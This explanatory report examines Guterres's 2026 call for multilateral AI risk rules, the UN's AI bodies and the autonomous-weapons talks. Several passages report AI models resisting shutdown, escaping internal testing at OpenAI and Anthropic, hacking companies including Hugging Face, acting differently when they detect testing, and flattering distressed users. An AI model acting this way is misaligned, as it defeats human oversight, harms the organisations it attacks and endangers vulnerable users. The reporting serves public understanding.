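# Guterres's 2026 call for international AI rules in place of voluntary national safeguards

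## Background: voluntary safeguards, binding rules and the powers of the UN

António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations, asked governments in September 2026 to manage the risks of artificial intelligence together. At a press conference on 16 September, he warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He raised the subject again on 22 September in his last address to the General Assembly before his second five-year term ends on 31 December 2026 (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, Reuters, 2026).

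### Frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse documents. When connected to other software, it can also carry out long tasks with little supervision, and engineers call such a system an agent. The companies that build the leading models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are often called frontier labs.

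A model stops being a "frontier" model when better ones appear, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Lawmakers need a more stable definition, and some have based theirs on computing power. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model is capable enough that it could cause "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Lawmakers like this measure because companies can count operations, but it is only a rough guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

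Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An operator whose stop command works only most of the time does not have control in this sense. Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a system obeys someone who wants to cause harm. The usual explanation of how it could happen starts with misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. An agent that pursues a task single-mindedly may treat a restriction, or its own shutdown, as an obstacle. If it is capable enough to get round that obstacle, clearer instructions may not fix the problem.

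By September 2026 this was no longer purely hypothetical. According to the news outlet Rudaw, scientists advising the UN reported in mid-2026 that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, and that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounted that models escaped from internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer and hacked companies. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) attributed that attack to OpenAI's agents. These escapes meet part of the definition, because the developers failed to keep their models within bounds, but they do not show that nobody could have stopped the models.

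The UN's scientists discussed the Hugging Face case in a brief dated 21 September. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, summarised their warning as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The case for acting on such a small risk rests on how bad the harm would be and on its being irreversible, so a reader can accept it without believing that disaster is likely.

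### Pledges, laws, declarations and treaties

A voluntary safeguard is a safety measure that a company or state adopts by choice and can drop without legal penalty. A binding rule is an obligation under a treaty, a law or a mandatory decision of the UN Security Council. Arguments about AI often refer to four kinds of instrument, which differ in who makes the commitment and the consequences of breaking it.

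The simplest is a company pledge. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed themselves to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, described what this would involve under the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: offices, access badges and company laptops, so that the outsiders could monitor safety practices. A pledge like this can be demanding. But if a company changes its mind, the evaluators hand back their badges, and no law punishes the company for the change. (A company that lies to customers about its practices may break consumer law, and one that has signed a contract may owe damages. Those are penalties for deception or breach of contract, and they don't make the safeguard itself compulsory.)

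A national law binds the companies within its reach, whether or not they agree with it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI and to manage the risks of very large models. Regulators can fine violators up to 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars. But South Korea's parliament could repeal the act without breaking a promise to anyone abroad, so between states a domestic law is itself a voluntary safeguard. Guterres's complaint about uneven restraint therefore covers countries with strict AI laws as well as countries with none, because a strict law in one country gives its neighbours no assurance that it will last and no protection from developers elsewhere.

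World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN in September 2024, alongside a broader document, the Pact for the Future. *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, says the two texts provide the mandate for a model of AI governance. Both are political declarations, in which governments state together what they intend to do. Neither is a treaty, so a government that ignores its commitments under the compact breaks no law. Diplomats still quote declarations to governments that fall short of them, and UN bodies can start work on the basis of them.

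A treaty creates legal obligations between the states that join it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Signing signals an intention to join, but the obligations begin only after a state ratifies, usually with its parliament's approval, and enough other states have ratified too. Even then, members need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and each may choose how to deal with private companies.

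"Binding" describes a rule's legal status, not its strictness. A treaty of general principles may require less of a laboratory than a voluntary pledge to admit inspectors. Legal force also does not guarantee that anyone checks compliance. UN India's *AI explained* counts more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines around the world and describes them as fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested, with many safety assessments left to the companies that build the technology. The "multilateral AI risk management framework" that Guterres asked for could in principle be a declaration or a treaty.

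### What each part of the UN can require

The UN's powers come from its Charter, a 1945 treaty that now binds 193 member states. The Charter divides authority among several bodies, none of which is a world legislature, and on a subject like AI most of them can only persuade.

Every member has one vote in the **General Assembly**. Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter allow it to discuss almost anything and to make recommendations to states. Its decisions bind members on some internal matters, above all the UN's budget, but would not bind them on AI safety. A resolution telling frontier labs to submit to inspection would not change the labs' legal duties, even if all 193 members voted for it.

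The Assembly can, however, set up expert bodies and start treaty negotiations, which is the usual route from a UN debate to a binding rule. But a treaty binds only the states that join. In 2017, at a conference the Assembly had convened, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It came into force in 2021, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so it binds no country that has the weapons. Negotiators can try to avoid this by requiring the most important states to ratify before a treaty takes effect. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 listed states to do so. Some never have, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Drafters of an AI treaty would also have to choose whether to make its entry into force depend on ratification by the United States and China.

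The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on all members without their individual consent. Under Article 25 of the Charter, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. Before imposing measures such as sanctions, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A decision then needs votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent ones: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

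The Council usually acts on a particular war or government, but it has sometimes made general rules. Resolution 1540, which it passed unanimously in 2004, requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. Some governments objected at the time that fifteen states were legislating for everyone else. In theory, the Council could do something similar for AI by declaring that uncontrolled development of frontier models threatens the peace and ordering states to regulate their laboratories, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each veto such a resolution.

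The Security Council's permanent members could not block a discussion as easily, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The Council held its first meeting on AI in 2023 (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*). It invited the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to brief it on 23 September 2026, but a briefing does not change anyone's obligations.

The **Secretary-General** runs the UN's staff and has no vote in either body. Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any matter that may threaten international peace to the Security Council's attention. Otherwise, the Secretary-General can speak publicly, convene governments and commission expert advice, as in 2023, when the UN created a 39-member advisory body on AI that included technology executives, officials and academics. Guterres can propose a framework and a date for it,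 but he cannot require states to negotiate, and his successor does not have to take up the proposal.

Even a binding UN rule would apply to a company only indirectly, because treaties and Council decisions of this kind place duties on states. For a rule on testing to change what a San Francisco laboratory does, the United States would have to accept the rule, give it effect in American law and enforce it.

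### The mood of September 2026

Guterres spoke at a time when people inside the AI industry were publicly raising alarm. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that the companies' safety work cannot withstand competitive pressure, not that it is fake. Researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more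 capable than people. His estimate is a personal judgement with no agreed method behind it, and it differs greatly from the "slight" potential in Borenstein's account of the UN brief.

Company heads joined in within days. Amodei published a plan for slowing development, and *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and from Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that market forces would push companies to make their models safe, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). President Trump said on 14 September that the United States already had guardrails. ABC News noted that Amodei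 and Altman were calling for a slower pace while continuing to advance their own systems.

The newsletter Interconnects wrote that Coxon's resignation had carried talk of extinction further than even seasoned commentators would have predicted, because "fear sells". Polls from the same month found that Americans were worried. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found on 18 September that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38 percent of adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

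Some of this unease predates the September headlines. In the same poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share little changed from March, months before Coxon resigned. Fifty-two percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

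## What Guterres asked governments to do

Guterres based his appeal on warnings from people "on the frontlines" of AI development, which he said governments could not ignore, when he spoke to reporters on 16 September, according to Xinhua. In the General Assembly six days later, he asked the leading AI countries to share information on emerging risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. He also asked governments in general to create the conditions for responsible pacing and to work towards a risk management framework with independent oversight. He did not specify a legal form for any of these requests. The AI measure he has asked governments to write into international law is a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control.

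### Earlier appeals, from 2017 to July 2026

Guterres raised AI in 2017, in his first address to the opening of the General Assembly. He said it could "transform lives in spectacular fashion" but might also have a dramatic effect on labour markets, global security and "the very fabric of societies". UNRIC lists this as an early call for AI controls, but the passage is a warning and makes no request. In a speech in Geneva on 6 July 2026, Guterres recalled that only two other leaders had mentioned AI in 2017 (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN transcript).

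By 2023 Guterres had moved from warning about AI to supporting new institutions. He welcomed the idea of a new UN body when the Security Council first met on AI that July, and named possible models, including the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The first inspects nuclear sites and can catch a government breaking its commitments, while the second assesses research and can only tell governments what the evidence shows. The UN has since created an AI counterpart to the climate panel. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), held on 1 July, Guterres presented its two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

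In December 2024 Guterres urged the Security Council to help establish international guardrails and warned that delay could heighten the risks to peace, as UN Geneva reported in *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024). In September 2025 he told the Council that AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt critical infrastructure in minutes, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. He also cited arms control and aviation safety as fields where governments had agreed on rules and built institutions, according to the UN's account in Global Issues, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025).

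In the Geneva speech that opened the Global Dialogue, Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. On safety, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems", or minimum standards, and for common methods to evaluate and verify risks. His red lines concerned human rights. Machines could inform high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and police work, but people had to make those decisions and answer for them. On capacity, he promised to send the Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would help countries acquire skills, data and affordable computing power. On transparency, he wanted major AI companies to disclose their systems' carbon emissions and use of water and land, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

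He also called for an AI Child Safety Pledge covering any system a child can access. Before deploying such a system, a company would have to test it specifically for children's safety, under independent oversight. The company would also have to prevent its AI from generating sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove any that appeared. If a child showed signs of distress, the system would have to stop and connect the child to human support.

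In Geneva, Guterres said AI was advancing "at runaway speed", but he did not ask anyone there to slow it down. He added pacing to his requests in September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's plan had made the speed of development a public issue.

### The argument about pauses

Guterres gave nearly half of his remarks on 16 September to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He said that some of the people building the technology wanted a pause and many wanted guardrails, but that voluntary pauses would not address the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied".

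An isolated pause is one that only a few countries or companies observe. If American labs stopped training new models and Chinese labs carried on, the pause might do little except change who was ahead. An unverifiable pause is one that outsiders cannot confirm, because a data centre training a frontier model may look much the same from outside as one serving existing customers. A pause is uneven when the parties stop different things. One country might halt all large training runs while another only delays public releases and keeps building more powerful models in private.

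Getting more labs to join a pause would solve only the problem of pausing alone. Even if every frontier lab announced a pause, each would still have to trust the others to comply, and a lab that suspected a rival of cheating might restart its own work. Guterres called this danger "a race to the bottom on AI safety", in which competitors weaken their safeguards because each fears falling behind.

His argument shows that such pauses are not enough, but they could still help. If the leading lab stopped alone, the most capable models would arrive later by roughly the length of its lead, giving safety researchers extra weeks or months to work. Guterres also said that if governments believed development should slow when the risks became too great, they would need "more than good intentions". That commits him to some way of verifying a slowdown, but not to the view that one is due now.

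At the same press conference he named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Researchers on AI risk usually reserve "existential" for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Inequality hardly fits that definition, so Guterres was probably calling the three some of the gravest problems, not estimating the chance of extinction. Lederer (2026), in *UN chief says power has polarized the world*, reported that he returned to these threats on 22 September and traced them to power, including an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals.

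In Guterres's account, a small group of companies and countries controls the most advanced AI systems, and everyone else bears the risks without a say in the decisions. This helps to explain why his proposals combine safety tests with money for poorer countries. Global Issues' *UN chief warns of a world in chaos* (2026) reported that he had already insisted in January 2026 that humanity must steer technology, "not the other way around". Concentrated power and the loss of human control over AI are separate concerns, and a reader can share one without the other.

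### The five requests of 22 September

Slodkowski quoted Guterres as saying that the countries "leading this technological revolution" must share information, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. Guterres did not name those countries. The United States and China belong on any list, but it is less clear whether he meant to include countries such as France or South Korea.

**Sharing information on emerging safety risks** would first require governments to get incident reports from their own labs, because the company that built a dangerous model holds most of the information about it. States adopted a similar arrangement for nuclear power in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, with a convention that requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could harm them. But a release of radiation is comparatively easy to recognise, and Guterres did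 not say what counts as an emerging AI risk. The term would surely cover a model that breaks out of its test environment, but it might not cover one that only does better than expected on a hacking test.

He also did not say who would receive the information, which matters because a detailed report of a new weakness could help someone exploit it. Two days before the address, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification mechanism for Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to consider. It would cover AI incidents with national security implications and include only the two countries.

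**Cooperation on testing and evaluation** could mean agreeing on common methods, so that officials in Washington can interpret a test result from Beijing. More ambitiously, governments might let foreign experts examine a model before its release. An evaluation tests what a model can do, or whether its safeguards hold when somebody tries to get round them. Companies would worry about exposing trade secrets, and governments about exposing military ones. Guterres had requested common methods in Geneva, which is closer to the first kind of cooperation. He had also wanted systems that children can reach to be tested before deployment, but his September request for cooperation set no such condition for frontier models. A country could therefore cooperate fully on tests and still let a company release a model that had failed them.

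**Common safeguards** would be measures that all the leading countries apply. For example, every lab might have to show that it can shut down all running copies of a model, or that it can protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft. A government could comply by writing the agreed measures into national law or, more weakly, by getting its companies to promise to follow them. Guterres did not specify which measures he meant or how demanding they should be. Governments would accept a low standard more easily, but a careless lab could then advertise that it met the international norm.

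**Responsible pacing**, a request to the whole Assembly, is the vaguest of the five. Guterres asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", but did not go as far as asking them to slow it. On 16 September he had described what sounds like one of those conditions, a shared understanding of when more powerful systems may require stronger safeguards or "additional measures". Governments could act on that by agreeing on warning signs in advance. For instance, they might decide that if a model proves able to copy itself to outside computers, its developer must stop training it until independent testers are satisfied with the safeguards.

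Guterres did not say whether "responsible pacing" should apply to the training of AI models, their release or their use. He also did not say how to measure the pace or who could order a lab to wait. The phrase is useful for gathering support because it is acceptable both to people who favour a moratorium and to people who think the present pace is already responsible, but negotiators would have to work out almost all the details.

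His last request was that governments "work towards" **a multilateral AI risk management framework** with "credible and independent oversight". Such a framework would involve several states, but not necessarily all 193 UN members. *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reported that Guterres pointed to the Global Digital Compact, the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel as existing foundations. For the framework to work, governments would also have to decide which models it covers, who tests them and what happens when a test reveals a serious danger.

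In Geneva, Guterres had described the members of the Scientific Panel as independent of "any Government, any company, any institution", which suggests what he meant by independent oversight. An overseer would find that standard harder to meet than the Panel does, because the Panel can work from published evidence, while an overseer needs companies and their governments to grant access to unreleased models. Guterres did not say whether overseers could enter a laboratory, publish findings against a government's wishes or penalise anyone. He also left unclear how far the framework would apply to military AI. The Global Dialogue deals with civilian AI, though Guterres acknowledged in Geneva that the same models and chips "have moved onto the battlefield".

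Some of Guterres's requests are easier to verify than others. Observers could check whether a government had shared an incident report or taken part in a joint test. It is harder to check whether a government is working towards safeguards or a framework, because it can claim to be doing so if it sends diplomats to meetings.

### Dialogue between the leading AI countries

Much of this depends on cooperation between rival countries. On 16 September, Guterres urged global competitors in AI to cooperate against its threats (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026). In the General Assembly, he appealed to the countries at the forefront of AI to strengthen dialogue, transparency, trust and cooperation (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

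*Путь к многополярности* ("The path to multipolarity", 2026), published by ИноСМИ (InoSMI), a Russian website that publishes translations of foreign texts, contains part of the address. In it, Guterres accepts that competition will remain part of international relations but distinguishes it from confrontation. He argues that healthy competition can stimulate innovation, provided that conditions keep it stable and make cooperation easier where countries cannot do without it. He warned against the "great fracture", a division of the world into two blocs with separate economic, technological and security systems. Such a split would make common safety testing harder, because experts in one bloc might have no access to the other's AI models.

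Moyo reported that Guterres cited the Cold War as a precedent, saying that nuclear rivals had set up mechanisms to reduce misunderstandings, manage escalation and prevent catastrophe, and that AI requires "the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships and aircraft in 1972. They made both agreements while still aiming missiles at each other, which supports Guterres's view that competitors can cooperate on a shared danger.

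But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated both of those arrangements between themselves, so they are at least as good a precedent for direct talks between Washington and Beijing as for a framework for the whole UN. Guterres wanted both, and he did not explain which should come first or how a bilateral deal would feed into a multilateral one. Slodkowski noted that Xi was not in New York to hear him. Guterres had taken a similar message to Shanghai in July, though, when he urged governments and technology companies at a conference to ensure that AI benefits all countries (Global Issues' *Guterres: AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'* (2026)).

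### The one-year deadline

Guterres set a deadline for his main request in Barbados on 23 November, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). In September he had asked governments only to work towards one. The deadline at least lets outsiders check whether governments have produced a text by late November 2027. Guterres will have been out of office for almost eleven months by then, so someone else will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

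Whether a year is long enough depends on what governments are trying to write. The nuclear notification convention took five months, but it covered one narrow duty and was negotiated just after a disaster. The Council of Europe needed about two years to negotiate its fairly permissive AI convention. Governments could finish a declaration of principles in a year. A treaty that let inspectors into frontier labs would probably take much longer, unless an accident made governments act faster. The Global Dialogue is due to meet again in New York in 2027, so they will have at least one scheduled opportunity to discuss a draft.

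In the Security Council on 24 November, the day after he set the deadline, Guterres called for common baselines and company accountability. He had raised both in Geneva, where he argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account". Accountability could place very different burdens on a company, such as publishing its test results or paying for the harm its model causes.

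### Binding rules, voluntary pauses and national safeguards

Guterres asked for a binding rule on autonomous weapons, but not on AI in general. His July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026 to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without human control. He told the Geneva meeting that such weapons "must be banned by international law" and noted that states were already discussing them. In the September address he said that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

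He did not use similar language about the risk management framework, so governments could meet his request without a treaty, perhaps with technical standards. He did call the UN Charter a binding starting point in the September address, but the Charter contains no rules on AI.

Some headlines made the address sound more forceful than it was. The headline on Slodkowski's report says Guterres called for "AI curbs", while the opening sentence says he urged leaders to "regulate" the technology. "Regulate" is fair if it includes standards without legal force. "Curbs" overstates his five requests, because none would by itself limit what a laboratory may build, though an agreed system of pacing could do so later. The headline on Moyo's article leads with killer robots, the subject on which Guterres did demand a prohibition.

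Guterres also demanded national action, though he thought it insufficient. In remarks on 16 September criticising voluntary pauses, Xinhua reported, he said that governments must assume their responsibilities and that the first of these is to protect their citizens, including from AI. He added that global coordination was "also indispensable" because the risks cross borders.

In July, Guterres made a different complaint, this one about national rules. He said in Geneva that when countries do not align on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, the result is "a patchwork of incompatible rules" that raises costs and protects no one. Governments could meet this objection by harmonising their laws instead of replacing them. One could infer from his argument that his complaint about uneven restraint also covers national laws, but he did not say so.

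Guterres also supported some voluntary measures. In the Geneva speech, he proposed the child safety pledge and asked companies to disclose their environmental footprint, both of which depend on companies choosing to take part.

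## The UN's AI bodies and what they may do

The UN has two bodies devoted to AI, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Panel's 40 experts assess research, and the Dialogue brings governments and others together for up to two days a year. Neither has authority over a state or a company. Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons separately under a 1980 treaty, and any member government can block a decision in those talks.

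### From an advisory report to a resolution

Both bodies began as recommendations from the High-Level Advisory Body, a 39-member group that Guterres convened in 2023. In September 2024 its members published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which proposed a scientific panel and twice-yearly policy talks, as well as a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office inside the UN. They did not recommend an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but wrote that governments might have to consider one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

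On 22 September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact. In it, they committed to creating the panel and the dialogue, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*. Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, called the compact the world's "first common agreement" on how to govern AI. The compact left the size, powers and working methods of the new bodies to later talks led by Spain and Costa Rica.

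Those talks produced resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It confines both bodies to "the non-military domain" and cuts the originally proposed twice-yearly talks to one short meeting a year. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, so the United States let it pass, but within six months an American diplomat was calling both bodies an overreach.

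### How governments chose the Scientific Panel

Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General must publish selection criteria, hold an open call and send the General Assembly a list of 40 people to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their independence.

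Guterres selected the scientific panel's first 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's digital office, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). They include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. Minkara writes on a page of the UN's Washington information centre that the members come from companies, governments and civil society as well as universities.

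The United States insisted on a recorded vote when the list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026. The Assembly voted 117 to two in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported.

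The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so her objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel might lead to. Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but thought the expert Russia nominated was too close to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

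The vote showed that a large majority of the Assembly supports UN work on AI, but the main opponent is the United States, where most of the frontier labs are.

### What the Panel may report, and what it found in 2026

Under the resolution, the Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can report that a kind of safeguard often fails in tests, for example, but they cannot tell governments to ban the models that rely on it. The resolution gives them the task of synthesising "existing research" and does not mention running their own tests. They produce one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when they think a subject needs one, such as the September brief that discussed the attack on Hugging Face.

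Besides weapons, the military exclusion covers malicious uses of chemistry and biology where they concern the military domain, according to the Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The Panel would not assess the risk of an army losing control of a powerful model, even if a rival government were worried about it.

The Panel released its report on 1 July 2026, and the findings on testing are the most relevant to what Guterres later requested. Some laws require developers to disclose information, but government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share. The Panel wrote that without independent assessments like those for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

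Outside testers would not fully solve this. If a model memorised the answers to a public test during training, a high score reveals little about its ability. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which can make a dangerous model look safe. AI agents are even harder to assess because their behaviour depends on the software they can use and the other agents they interact with. The Panel concluded that testers should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, not just the model.

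Meanwhile, the models keep improving. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. The Panel also cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had doubled every four to seven months. The Panel believes reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are still lacking.

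Its figures on computing power help explain why poorer countries care about who writes the rules. In 2025, the United States had 75 percent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15 percent and all other countries combined had 10 percent. Most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, so if the UN set a safety standard, few of its members could check for themselves whether a company met it.

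The members also described benefits. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and has saved thousands from preventable blindness because there were already clinics to treat them. The harms they described include chatbots that flatter distressed users and reinforce suicidal thoughts.

The Panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for firm evidence may get it too late to act on it. It also acknowledged that there is little evidence on whether existing rules, codes and pledges work in practice. These points give some support to acting early, but they do not show that binding international rules would work better than voluntary safeguards. The Panel thought that a balanced approach would combine the two.

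Such passages come close to the limit of the mandate. Members wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and called a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks among developers, governments and scientists. A government that already suspects overreach could quote both statements as policy advice. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. The first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

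### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", the resolution's term for what in practice are companies, researchers and campaign groups. It alternates between Geneva and New York, alongside another UN conference. For each meeting, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who write a summary afterwards. Governments do not have to approve the summary, so it is not binding.

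More than 3,000 people attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, far more governments took part than in the invitation-only AI summits that countries such as Britain and France have hosted since 2023.

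Its written result was modest. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* names the co-chairs as Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence". According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks, and another is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit. Human rights, children and international cooperation also came up repeatedly, CADE noted. Few governments would dispute any of this, whatever their views on slowing AI down.

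In Geneva, Guterres announced that more than 20 countries had backed a UN-supported network to help other countries build AI skills and infrastructure, UNRIC reported.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue, and on what terms.

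This is the closest the UN has to a scheduled negotiation on Guterres's framework, and it happens to fit his deadline of November 2027. But the resolution calls for common understandings on priorities, which could be as general as the convergence in Geneva. Because it uses the word "agree", a reluctant government could also hold out for weaker language.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. They had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years when they met for a review conference in November 2026. Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of that year, and the conference was the last opportunity to start on one before then.

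By then even supporters of a ban were planning for later dates. In October a group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans. Løvold saw the 29 October vote, in which 163 countries backed a resolution, as a sign of broad political support for controls on AI weapons.

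The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, while Russia's delegates raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already cover such weapons. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of supporters, but Jurist described the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

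The conference agreed to two more years of work, in 2027 and 2028, during which a group of government experts will draft "an international instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, took a view closer to the Red Cross's. The group at least has a text to produce, but any of the governments that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028.

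Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the convention. After talks under the same convention disappointed them, governments negotiated separate treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties have more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might be agreed sooner than a protocol but still leave out the armies most likely to use them.

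The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons, so even complete success there would leave out most military AI. An army might use a frontier model to plan operations or break into computer networks, and the model's operators could lose control of it even if it never fired a weapon. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution urging responsible use of military AI, but the resolution is not legally binding.

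### Which body could carry each request

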